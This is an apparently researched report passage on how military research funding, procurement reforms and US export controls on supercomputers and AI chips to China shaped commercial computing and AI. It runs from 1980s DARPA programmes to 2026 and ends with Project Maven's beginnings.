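A civilian project in Japan helped justify this military spending. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort with the country's electronics firms to build computers that could reason. In his first written proposal for Strategic Computing, in September 1982, Kahn cited competition with Japan as the reason for spending so much. He noted that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology, and called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". In his next draft, in May 1983, the Soviet Union replaced Japan as the main threat.

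Congress took the Japanese project more seriously than DARPA did. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist whose work DARPA had long funded, warned in a 1983 book with the writer Pamela McCorduck that Japan was about to take over AI. He repeated the warning to a House committee. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Battista recommended giving the programme much more than the $50 million Cooper had requested.

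Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and decided that its researchers were far behind and heading in the wrong direction. Cooper later admitted that he had used the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress. The officials making the argument about Japan did not believe it, so an internal paper naming the country as a rival is weaker evidence than usual that fear drove the decision. Their superior, Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's research chief, was more worried, and so were the legislators who approved the money. Congress might have approved it even without the Japanese threat, because defence budgets were already rising under President Reagan and DARPA had a good reputation on Capitol Hill.

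Some of the money went to contracts with young AI companies, including Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which sold expert systems and tools for building them, and Thinking Machines, which built computers with thousands of processors working in parallel. DARPA also planned to supply researchers and students with powerful computers. AI laboratories at the time favoured Lisp machines, computers designed to run the AI programming language Lisp.

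Military money reached the AI industry through these contracts, but historians can only infer how much of the boom it caused. It was probably decisive for Thinking Machines. *Computer technology*, John Alic's 2003 review of Roland and Shiman's book in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 90 per cent of the company's massively parallel computers went to federal agencies or defence contractors. Expert systems had more commercial support. Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker, had used one since 1980 to check that customers' orders contained the right parts, and other large companies followed.

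The market for Lisp machines collapsed from 1987, partly because cheaper general-purpose workstations could now run the same programs. DARPA had supported both kinds of computer. Sun Microsystems' workstation came out of DARPA-funded research at Stanford University, and Heinrich reports that in 1983 the agency gave universities money to buy the company's machines. Sun was selling as much as 80 per cent of its output to academic institutions.

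In November 1987 Jack Schwartz, who was sceptical of AI, took charge of DARPA's computing office and cut its AI funding. His cuts probably deepened a decline in the market for Lisp machines that had already begun. After about 1990 what remained of Strategic Computing became part of a wider federal effort on supercomputers and networks. Japan's project ended in 1992. It had produced working parallel computers but no commercial market for them, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

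### Relying on the commercial market

Japanese competition did more damage in memory chips. American firms' share of the world's production of dynamic memory chips, the standard kind in computers, fell from 90 per cent in 1975 to 5 per cent by 1986, according to Heinrich. Figures like these can exaggerate the decline. Estimates of Japan's share left out IBM, which made more such chips than any other company, according to a Forbes article quoted by Slomovic. The Pentagon nevertheless feared that American weapons would come to depend on Japanese suppliers.

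A Defense Science Board task force argued in February 1987 that US forces relied on superior technology, which increasingly meant electronics, and that the best electronics required the best semiconductors. It reasoned that a country could stay ahead in semiconductors only by making them in large volumes, and only commercial customers bought enough to support that. If American firms lost those customers, the armed forces would soon have to get their most advanced chips from abroad. The military, whose orders had helped lower chip costs for other buyers in the 1960s, now needed commercial orders to lower its own.

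The task force recommended a joint institute for chip manufacturing. Fourteen American companies founded a similar body, SEMATECH, that year, and the federal government agreed to pay about half its costs, or roughly $100 million a year. The Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) identifies DARPA as the main government funder. VHSIC had paid firms to make chips for weapons, whereas SEMATECH used defence money to help them compete for civilian customers. American chip makers recovered in the early 1990s, but it is hard to tell how much SEMATECH contributed. Heinrich credits Silicon Valley's recovery mostly to new products, such as chips designed for a single application. The Pentagon helped some of these products by buying them. LSI Logic, a leading maker of such chips, got more than a fifth of its revenue from military sales by the end of the Cold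 War.

In their 1992 book *Beyond Spinoff*, Alic and four co-authors argued that spin-off had become the exception, and that governments could no longer count on defence research to keep commercial industry competitive. Commercial firms were by then ahead in many of the technologies that both sectors used, and the Pentagon's specifications and accounting rules kept defence work separate from the rest of the economy. Mowery likewise finds that in computing and semiconductors, technology now often flows from civilian uses to military ones.

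Sun does not fit this pattern well, since it grew out of military research in the 1980s. But DARPA had funded general computer research at a university, and the researchers were free to start a company with the results. Defence contractors that built specialised products found it much harder to sell to civilians. Lockheed, for example, made reconnaissance satellites but struggled to compete in commercial communications satellites.

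William Perry was the Pentagon's research chief when it planned VHSIC, and in 1987 he said he was disappointed that the programme had only partly succeeded in bringing commercial chip makers and defence contractors together. As Defense Secretary, he tried to remove one of the barriers between them. Despite the 1992 law favouring commercial technology, buyers still relied on thousands of military specifications, many of which set out how suppliers had to make and test a product. In a memorandum of June 1994, Perry ordered the armed services to describe the performance they needed and leave the method to the supplier. Where that was impractical, they were to use commercial standards. Programme managers would normally need a waiver to use a military specification.

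## Four statistical studies of what state contracts do to commercial innovation

Histories of IBM, Fairchild and Strategic Computing cannot show how much commercial progress would have happened without military money, because each is a single case. Economists try to address this by comparing many firms, industries or places that received different amounts of state money. But governments often give contracts to promising firms and growing industries, which might have done well anyway. A convincing study therefore has to use differences in state support that had little to do with the recipients' commercial prospects.

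### Adding to private research or displacing it

A government contract can displace private research if a firm uses the public money for work it would have paid for itself, or moves scarce engineers from commercial projects to military ones. Economists call this crowding out. The opposite, crowding in, happens when a contract leads a firm to spend more of its own money on research. The contract might pay for a laboratory that civilian projects can also use, or lead the firm to expect large orders. In an article for the London School of Economics, three economists wrote that there was plenty of anecdotal evidence about the good and bad effects of defence research on growth, but little systematic evidence.

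*The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2025) compared public and private research spending across industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years. It also studied individual firms in France. A government might support an industry because it is booming or in trouble, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The economists therefore relied on changes in public funding that they could predict from defence research budgets, which depend largely on wars and politics. When a country's defence research budget grows, aerospace, for example, gains far more than food processing, whatever is happening in their commercial markets.

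Moretti and colleagues found that government-funded research crowds in private research. On average, a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led to about a 5 to 6 per cent increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm. The dollar effect depends on how much each side was already spending. In an industry with $1 billion of public research and $4 billion of private research, an extra $100 million from the government would bring in another $200 million to $240 million from firms. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries, so a defence programme meant to put one country ahead may also speed up research by its rivals' firms.

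One weakness of the study is that countries with growing defence research budgets often buy more weapons too. Firms may do extra research to win those orders, as Texas Instruments did when it paid for Jack Kilby's work on the integrated circuit. Some of the effect the study attributes to research funding could therefore come from expected sales. This matters less for judging whether military demand speeds up commercial research than it would for a finance ministry choosing between grants and purchases.

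### What wartime contracts left behind

Some effects of military research take decades to appear. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) studied the contracts of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the American wartime agency that spent heavily on radar. Before the war, the federal government funded very little research outside agriculture. Between 1940 and 1945, the office signed more than 2,200 contracts with firms and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents.

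Gross and Sampat identified 3,137 patented inventions that came from this wartime effort, including some from the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. They sorted all US patents into clusters by county and field of technology, so that communications patents in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, formed one cluster. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that the office funded, then compared the number of patents filed each year from 1930 to 1970.

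Clusters with high and low shares had grown at about the same rate before the war, but by 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with no funding. In Middlesex County, where MIT's Radiation Laboratory developed radar, communications patents rose almost thirtyfold during the war and then fell back to their pre-war level. By 1965 they were more than ten times that level.

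Gross and Sampat think it unlikely that the office chose places and technologies that were about to grow quickly anyway, because it chose projects to help win the war and gave little thought to civilian demand. For example, it put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because it saw rockets as weapons for future wars. The similar growth rates before 1940 support their view but cannot rule out another wartime change that affected the same clusters.

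Most of the later growth came from firms that had not worked for the office, and from patents that did not cite its inventions. The growth also did not depend on the Cold War research money that followed, since the effect was similar in clusters with many or few government-funded patents after the war. Gross and Sampat conclude that the wartime work started clusters which then sustained themselves, as established firms moved in, new ones opened and inventors built on each other's ideas. The effect was about twice as large in clusters with a leading university nearby.

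The effect appeared only in the 5 per cent of counties that had produced the most patents in the 1930s, and it was strongest in electrical and electronic technology. Military money strengthened places that were already inventive and did not create new centres elsewhere. Some of the growth may have been relocation, because patenting declined after the war in clusters that had received only a little funding. If inventors moved from those places to Massachusetts, the national gain was smaller than the local gains.

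Gross and Sampat compared patents in the United States with those in Britain and France to see whether the United States as a whole had gained. Patenting in the technologies that the office had funded most heavily grew over 50 per cent more in the United States after the war. This suggests a national gain, but Britain had its own wartime radar research, and the two European economies may have recovered faster in some technologies than in others. The comparison is also less useful for judging whether military research increased invention worldwide or moved it to the United States.

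### Open calls and narrow calls

In 2018 the US Air Force went further than Perry's 1994 memorandum and let some suppliers choose the product as well as the method. The conventional calls in its Small Business Innovation Research programme, which funds research at small firms, had asked for very specific things, such as a method of measuring the health of high-impedance resistive materials. The new open calls invited firms to propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

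In *Opening up Military Innovation*, Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024) could compare the effects of the two types of call because the Air Force ran both at the same time and judged them in the same way. Three officials scored each application independently, and the Air Force funded the highest-scoring ones until the money ran out. Firms just above the funding cutoff were probably about as good as those just below it, so if the winners did much better afterwards, the award was the likely reason. The main sample covered 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme.

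An open award raised a firm's chance of later winning a defence contract outside the programme by about 11 percentage points, its chance of attracting venture capital by about 12, and its chance of obtaining a patent by about 9. A conventional award had no positive effect on any of these, even though it was worth about $150,000, compared with about $50,000 for an open award. A conventional award did seem to make a firm more likely to win further awards from the same programme, but the evidence for this was weaker.

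The gap could arise because open and conventional calls attracted different firms. Almost 10 per cent of open applicants had already raised venture capital, compared with about 2 per cent of conventional ones. But Howell and colleagues also studied 507 firms that had applied first to a conventional call and later to an open one, and among these an open award still raised the chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points. Within the conventional programme, awards increased patenting more when the call had attracted a wider variety of proposals than when it was very narrow. Openness itself therefore seems to help firms win contracts and produce patents. The effect on venture capital was less certain among the 507 firms, so it may depend more on who applies.

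Howell and colleagues argue that the difference arises because a firm often knows of a military use for its technology that the Air Force has not thought of. An open call lets the firm look for a military buyer for something it is already developing for civilian customers. If it finds one, it can show investors that a very large second customer is interested, and further research on the product can pay off in both markets. A firm that answers a narrow call may end up with a product that only the Air Force could want. If the Air Force then loses interest, the firm's experience is most useful for winning another award. Critics call firms that live on such awards "SBIR mills", after the programme's initials.

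A comparison with another department supports this explanation. In an earlier study, Howell found that Department of Energy awards under the same federal programme had strong positive effects. The department's calls were broader, often covering a whole area such as solar hardware and software, and more of its winners were newcomers.

Microeconomic Insights' *How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, a summary by the study's own economists, calls the evidence compelling and says reforms like this one can "dramatically improve outcomes". The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. Based on the study's statistical test, the true effect on defence contracts could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 21 percentage points. The study also cannot show whether venture capitalists invested more in total or shifted money from firms that narrowly lost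 to the winners. The researchers were also partly insiders, since Jason Rathje worked for the Air Force and Sabrina Howell held an unpaid Pentagon post in order to do the research.

The study's main success story is Anduril, which makes military hardware and software. It received its first government contract through an open call in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in further contracts by the end of 2023. Anduril is a better example of a new firm entering the defence market than of military money helping civilian products.

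### Why data can serve two products at once

A firm can use the same data for both a government product and a commercial one, unlike money or engineers' time, which it can use only once. For example, it can use the same street video to train software that tracks a suspect through a city and software that tracks a customer through a shop. It can also adapt the algorithm trained for one product to the other, without going back to the video.

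Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, express this with two equations. For a given firm and type of contract, they can be written in simplified form as:

C = F(D, P, S, N₁)

G = H(D, P, S, N₂)

C is the firm's output of commercial software, and G is its output of government software. D is government data, P is private data, and S is anything else both products can share, such as tools for handling large datasets. All three appear in both equations because using them for one product leaves just as much for the other. N₁ and N₂ are the staff and equipment used for each product, and a firm that moves people to the government product has fewer left for the commercial one.

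More government data raises commercial output directly, and may raise it further if the firm learns to manage data better. But output can fall if the government contract takes too many engineers away from commercial work. The data may also add little if the firm could have used private data instead. Theory alone cannot show which effect is larger.

To measure the overall effect, Beraja and colleagues studied China's facial-recognition industry. They identified 7,837 firms, matched them with government contracts issued between 2013 and 2019, and counted the software products that the firms registered with the state. They used a machine-learning model to sort the products by intended customer. They then looked at each firm's first contract with a public security agency, such as a city police department. They counted a contract as rich in data if the number of high-resolution surveillance cameras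 the local government had bought per resident was above the median.

Over the next three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-poor contracts, an increase of about 20 per cent on their earlier output. This estimate allows for lasting differences between firms and industry-wide trends. Firms with data-rich contracts also released about 2.9 more government products, so the additional police work did not displace commercial work. The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts.

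Firms that won data-poor contracts also released more commercial software afterwards, by an estimated 5.8 products over the same three years. By these estimates, richer data accounts for about a quarter of the total increase among firms with data-rich contracts. The rest could come from money, reputation, the smaller amounts of data in data-poor contracts, or growth that was already under way when the firms won their first contract.

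Beraja and colleagues controlled for contract size, local income and the type of work, because police departments with many cameras might also offer larger contracts or be in richer cities. The result changed little. It also held when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai, and when they excluded contracts in a firm's home province, where political connections would probably be strongest. Firms with data-rich contracts also produced more data-management software, but this explained little of the increase in commercial AI products. The data, or algorithms trained on it, probably helped directly.

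The main weakness is that the economists inferred access to data from the number of cameras. A police department may have had thousands of cameras without letting a contractor keep the video. The sorting model's median accuracy in identifying the intended customer was also only 72 per cent. Counting new products doesn't measure their quality, although the result was similar for major releases alone.

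Even if government data helps the firms that receive it, the wider effects can be harmful. In a 2021 version of the paper, Beraja and colleagues warned that a surveillance state's demand for AI could distort the direction of innovation, take resources from other uses and infringe civil liberties. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that Chinese authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after local unrest. They argue that such technology can strengthen an autocratic government, whose demand then leads firms to develop it further for other uses. This feedback loop involves domestic security more than military competition. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages civilian firms and the armed forces to share technology, could produce a similar effect with military data, but these studies did not test that.

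### Applying the results to frontier models

The contracts in all four studies date from 2019 or earlier, before frontier models became a large commercial business. The balance between public and private money is also very different now, since cloud companies spend far more on data centres than defence ministries spend on frontier models.

Moretti and colleagues' estimated percentages give absurd results when private spending is this dominant. Suppose that frontier developers spent $100 billion on research and defence ministries added $1 billion. Raising the ministries' spending by 10 per cent would cost $100 million. If private research rose by 5 per cent in response, firms would spend another $5 billion, or $50 for every extra public dollar. Military contracts might still influence firms by leading them to expect much larger orders, or by making governments more willing to support the industry,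 but the historical average is a poor guide to the size of these effects.

The wartime results would be a better guide if a government paid for a large share of AI research and told researchers what to work on. Even then, most of the commercial benefit might come too late to affect a race that lasts only a few years, since patenting in Middlesex County did not rise sharply until the 1950s. The results also suggest that a crash programme would mostly strengthen places that already lead in AI.

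Investors can learn something about an unknown start-up from a $50,000 Air Force award, but they would learn almost nothing new about OpenAI or Anthropic from one. The difference between open and narrow calls may still matter to such firms. If the Pentagon buys a version of a model that a firm already sells to businesses, improvements made for one customer can often help the other. If it orders a model for a single weapon, the firm may have to take engineers away from commercial work and gain little from the project. The estimates apply more directly to small companies that build military products on frontier models.

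The data effect depends least on the size of the contract, because even a small contract can come with data that a firm could not buy. How much the data would improve a frontier model depends on what the firm already has. Developers can get enormous amounts of text and computer code elsewhere, so military reports might add little. Drone video and other battlefield data have fewer civilian substitutes and could be more useful if the contract allows the firm to train commercial models on them, though secrecy rules may prevent this.

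Military work on frontier models also uses compute. Like engineers' time, and unlike data, compute cannot be used for two projects at once, so a chip running a model for an army cannot also train the next commercial model. A large military order could therefore slow a firm's commercial work until the firm got more chips, even if data from the order later improved its products.

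## Export limits on computers and AI chips

Besides equipping their own armed forces, governments try to hold back those of rivals, sometimes by restricting what their companies sell abroad. The United States restricted exports of fast computers in the 1990s, and since October 2022 it has restricted exports of AI chips, the processors used to train and run models. It had military reasons both times, but most buyers were civilians. American companies stood to lose sales and lobbied for looser rules.

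### Rating a computer in MTOPS

During the Cold War, nuclear weapons designers and codebreakers used the fastest computers available, and the United States and its allies kept such machines from communist countries. This was practical while only a few firms made them, in small numbers. But personal computers sold in the millions, and in January 1985 the US Commerce Department gave up trying to control models such as the IBM PC-XT. Officials then needed a way to tell a supercomputer from an ordinary computer.

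At first the United States and Japan, the two main manufacturers, kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced it with a measure of speed, millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, explains that the formula took the number of operations each processor could complete in a second, adjusted it for the length of the numbers the processor worked on, and combined the results for the whole machine. The formula ignored software, so two computers with the same rating could perform very differently on a real problem.

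A company needed a licence to sell a computer above a certain rating to countries such as China and Russia. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces how that threshold rose. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) gives the dates of the increases to 28,000 and 85,000.

| Agreed or announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Took effect |
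| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1991 | 195 | 195 | 1992 |
| December 1993 | 1,500 | 1,500 | February 1994 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 | January 1996 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | July 1999 (civilian), early 2000 (military) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | February 2000 (civilian), August 2000 (military) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | October 2000 to February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | January to March 2001 |
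| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, and five of the seven increases came after June 1999.

### Why the threshold rose

Goodman and colleagues argue that limits on computers make sense only if important military problems require fast computers, hostile countries have the skills to use them, and governments can track the machines.

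By the mid-1990s governments were losing track of the computers they wanted to control. Ordinary computers get faster, while the computing power needed for a given problem stays the same or falls as software improves, so an ordinary computer can eventually solve it. The designers of the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter, used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By 1999 a desktop computer with a Pentium III chip could reach about 1,300 MTOPS, according to the Arms Control Association.

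Goodman and colleagues estimated that in mid-1995 governments could no longer control computers below about 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected this level to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Many of the military uses they identified, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 7,000 or 10,000 MTOPS. An export threshold could therefore still limit some of these uses, but probably not for long.

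Commercial demand caused much of this. Companies that made workstations, which were powerful desktop computers for engineers, had begun to build machines with 4 to 16 ordinary processors. Businesses bought these instead of mainframes, and their sales were growing by over 40 per cent a year. Customers could buy a small model and add processors later, and many bought from dealers, so the manufacturer often didn't know where a machine had gone or how fast it had become.

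Foreign supply is a weaker explanation. India, frustrated by the cost of foreign supercomputers and the conditions attached to them, introduced its own, the Param, in 1992, but it used Western processors. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a review by Congress's auditors, found that subsidiaries of American firms dominated the overseas market and that Japan, Germany and Britain had similar export limits. It concluded that China and Russia could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sellers without restrictions. The auditors also criticised the Stanford study for offering no empirical evidence that exports of faster machines could no longer be controlled.

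Johnson (2000), in *Export Controls*, told the Senate on GAO's behalf that other countries could assemble fast computers from parts, but that most of the parts came from American companies. GAO's December 2000 report *Export Controls* noted that people had linked uncontrolled computers to reach 70,000 MTOPS when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. However, a Pentagon analysis in 2001 concluded that such a cluster was less capable than a single fast computer. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, judged that limits on hardware were still workable, though much weaker than before.

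Looser limits also made it easier to divert computers to military users. After the 1996 increase in the limits, the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997, and exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine.

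### The computer makers' case

By 2001 the Pentagon favoured replacing hardware limits with controls on specialised military software. In the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001), William Reinsch, a Commerce official, argued that national security depended on the health of computer makers, which supplied the armed forces and intelligence agencies and made more than half their sales abroad. The military's growing reliance on commercial computers had become a reason to loosen a limit meant to protect the military. The group of countries that included China and Russia accounted for only 5 to 10 per cent of sales, but the industry was more interested in how fast China and India were growing.

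The final increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, followed a letter from an industry coalition. Companies told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO contacted the ten manufacturers the government had named and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Pentagon officials told the auditors that the new level was "driven by the market" and by what the administration thought it could control, not by military uses. Computers at or below that level could meet 98 per cent of the Pentagon's own computing needs.

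Faster chips explain only part of the increase in the civilian threshold, which rose more than fifteenfold between July 1999 and January 2002. A single chip's rating rose about fivefold from the Pentium III of 1999 to the Itanium, which was rated at 6,500 MTOPS. The threshold equaled about nine Pentium IIIs in 1999 and about 29 Itaniums in 2002, so officials were also letting companies export machines with more processors.

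When the United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS, the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinated export limits, kept theirs at 28,000. American companies could then export more freely than the foreign competitors they had warned about. The group adopted the American figure in December 2002, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records the change in US rules that followed.

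### The limits on AI chips

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, again using a theoretical measure of speed. A chip's score was how many trillion operations it could perform a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Exporters needed a licence if the score was at least 4,800 and the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100, from the American company Nvidia, could perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connections ran at 600 gigabytes a second, so exporters needed a licence to sell it to China.

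Because the limit applied only to chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the connections. It sold China the A800, an A100 with connections of 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, a similarly slowed version of its much faster H100. In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the condition on connections. It also began to consider a chip's density (its score divided by its area), so that companies could not replace one large chip with several small ones.

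Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored about 2,370, just under one of the new thresholds of 2,400. But the H20 had more memory than the H100, and its memory was faster, which often matters more than arithmetic speed for running a finished model. A single score could leave out much of what made a chip useful, as MTOPS ratings had for computers.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which would have limited AI chip sales to most of the world. It placed few restrictions on 18 close allies, capped chip imports for about 120 other countries, and blocked nearly all sales to a small group that included China and Russia. The rule was meant partly to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Nvidia opposed it, and critics warned that it would push buyers towards Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would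 withdraw the rule, days before companies were due to comply.

### From the H20 to the H200

The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. It reversed that decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

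In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the rules had allowed, if the government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The next month the Commerce Department said it would consider licences case by case for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and memory speed under a set limit. The H200 scores about 15,800, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips score too high to qualify. The payments gave Washington a financial reason to approve sales it had restricted on military grounds.

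Approvals led to few deliveries. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that licences were reaching more Chinese buyers. Washington may not have been the obstacle, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

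Beijing was also restricting imports. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that by August Beijing was admitting limited numbers of H200 chips. Each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China. Chinese firms could still use them in data centres abroad.

US checks on buyers also looked weak. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a November New York Times investigation, reports that the Commerce Department cleared a Beijing firm with an empty office to assemble H200 servers. The firm had ties to a company on a US blacklist.

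### How far behind China is

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker. Epoch, a research group, estimates that the site has as much computing power as 81,000 H100s and expects it to reach the equivalent of 141,000 in early 2028.

Chip production gives a broader picture of a country's compute than any single site can. Huawei's main problem there is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, and expects the gap to narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories make more. Over the same period, Nvidia's compute per gigabyte should grow from almost three times Huawei's to nine times. Multiplying the two gaps gives Nvidia a lead in total compute output of roughly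 200 to 1 in 2026 and 100 to 1 in 2028.

Those ratios overstate the national gap. Nvidia sells to the whole world, Huawei is not China's only chip designer, and Chinese companies also have older Nvidia chips and access to data centres abroad. The ratios also don't show how much of the gap the limits caused, because China's chip industry was already behind in 2022.

### Whether the limits work

Supporters of the limits point to the computing power China would gain without them. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so three million would match the capacity of 37 Horingers. Even one company's reported allowance of 100,000 would exceed Horinger's present capacity. eWeek's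 *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese technology leaders have cited a lack of compute when playing down hopes of overtaking the United States. This evidence mostly concerns civilian AI. It is harder to show that the limits held back the Chinese military, which has continued to seek Nvidia chips and needs far fewer of them than the whole economy does.

Critics reply that every chip Nvidia cannot sell gives Huawei a chance to sell its own. American computer makers made the same argument two decades earlier, warning that foreign firms would take their customers and spend the profits on research. The evidence that foreign firms gain customers differs from the evidence that they spend the profits on research.

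The harm to Nvidia has been small so far. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that the company sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, and that total H20 sales fell by $4 billion from the previous quarter. Nvidia's data-centre computing revenue still rose 50 per cent from a year earlier, to $33.8 billion, and a company growing this fast can pay for its next chip without sales in China.

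The benefit to Huawei could be more important. Early orders helped American chip makers cut their costs in the 1960s, and a protected market could do the same for Chinese ones. It could also improve their software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese chips unstable and full of bugs, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. Developers who have no choice will report the bugs and help fix them. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones.

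But more customers can speed up Huawei only if it can make more chips. While memory is scarce, extra demand mostly makes buyers wait longer, so the critics' argument should grow stronger towards 2028, as Chinese memory production increases. Lifting the limits also might not win the customers back. Beijing has kept out most H200s even though American licences are available, which suggests that it would reserve part of the market for Huawei whatever Washington did.

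### Why the AI-chip limits lasted better

Commercial pressure loosened both limits. In the 1990s officials raised the computer threshold whenever the industry's standard products were about to cross it. Nvidia first designed products to fit under the thresholds for AI chips, then obtained permission to sell some that exceeded them. The original score of 4,800 still triggers a licence requirement, but the government will now consider licensing chips with more than four times that score.

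The government loosened its limits on AI chips about as quickly as its earlier limits on computers. The computer thresholds set in January 1996 stood for three and a half years, and the government agreed to H200 sales a little over three years after the first AI-chip rule. But the AI-chip limits did more to keep the most advanced products out of China's reach. In 2002 China could buy computers powerful enough for almost everything the Pentagon did, while the January 2026 rule still excluded Blackwell chips.

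The main reason is that AI chips are harder to replace. In the 1990s a buyer could assemble a fast computer from chips that American companies sold freely for ordinary machines. Huawei can also link many weaker chips, but it has to make them first, which requires advanced memory and manufacturing equipment from a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries. Those governments also restrict exports of the equipment, which helps explain why Huawei still has to use older manufacturing processes. Because chip production depends on so few companies, some researchers have proposed using chips to check compliance with AI agreements.

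Fear of a rival also mattered. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe a common view after the Cold War that technology should flow more freely because the United States no longer faced a single strategic threat. By 2022 many officials in Washington saw China as such a threat, so they resisted the industry's arguments more. That resistance weakened in 2025, when the government began to take a share of the sales, but China's manufacturing problems remained. Huawei hopes to get around them by stacking circuits vertically, but Epoch does not expect the company's first AI chip of that kind until 2030.

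## How commercial AI models reached the US military, 2017 to 2026

While the United States was restricting China's access to AI chips, the Pentagon was trying to get commercial AI to American forces sooner. In 1980, the chips in weapons were often a decade behind commercial ones, but in May 2026 Pentagon staff could use one new commercial AI model on the day of its public release. Changing what an army can do takes much longer than giving its staff a new model, and there is less evidence about how much the military's abilities have changed.

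### Project Maven

By 2017 the US military had more drone video than its analysts could watch. That April Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, founded Project Maven to use machine learning to help them. In the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he told the new team to start with software to detect and classify objects in footage from the campaign against Islamic State. He wanted the team to work in 90-day sprints. According to a Department of Defense article, the immediate goal was to cover 38 classes of object.

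Work had already seen a cheap demonstration. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, a start-up trained a model on unclassified drone video for $120,000. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared.

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven day to day, wanted Google to work on the project. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor first approached Google's two AI research laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, without success. Google Cloud was looking for customers and agreed. It signed in September 2017 as part of a push to sell cloud services to the government, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Gizmodo reported that Google executives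 described the contract as worth about $9 million. That is very little for a company of Google's size, so Google probably signed mainly for the larger government contracts that might follow.

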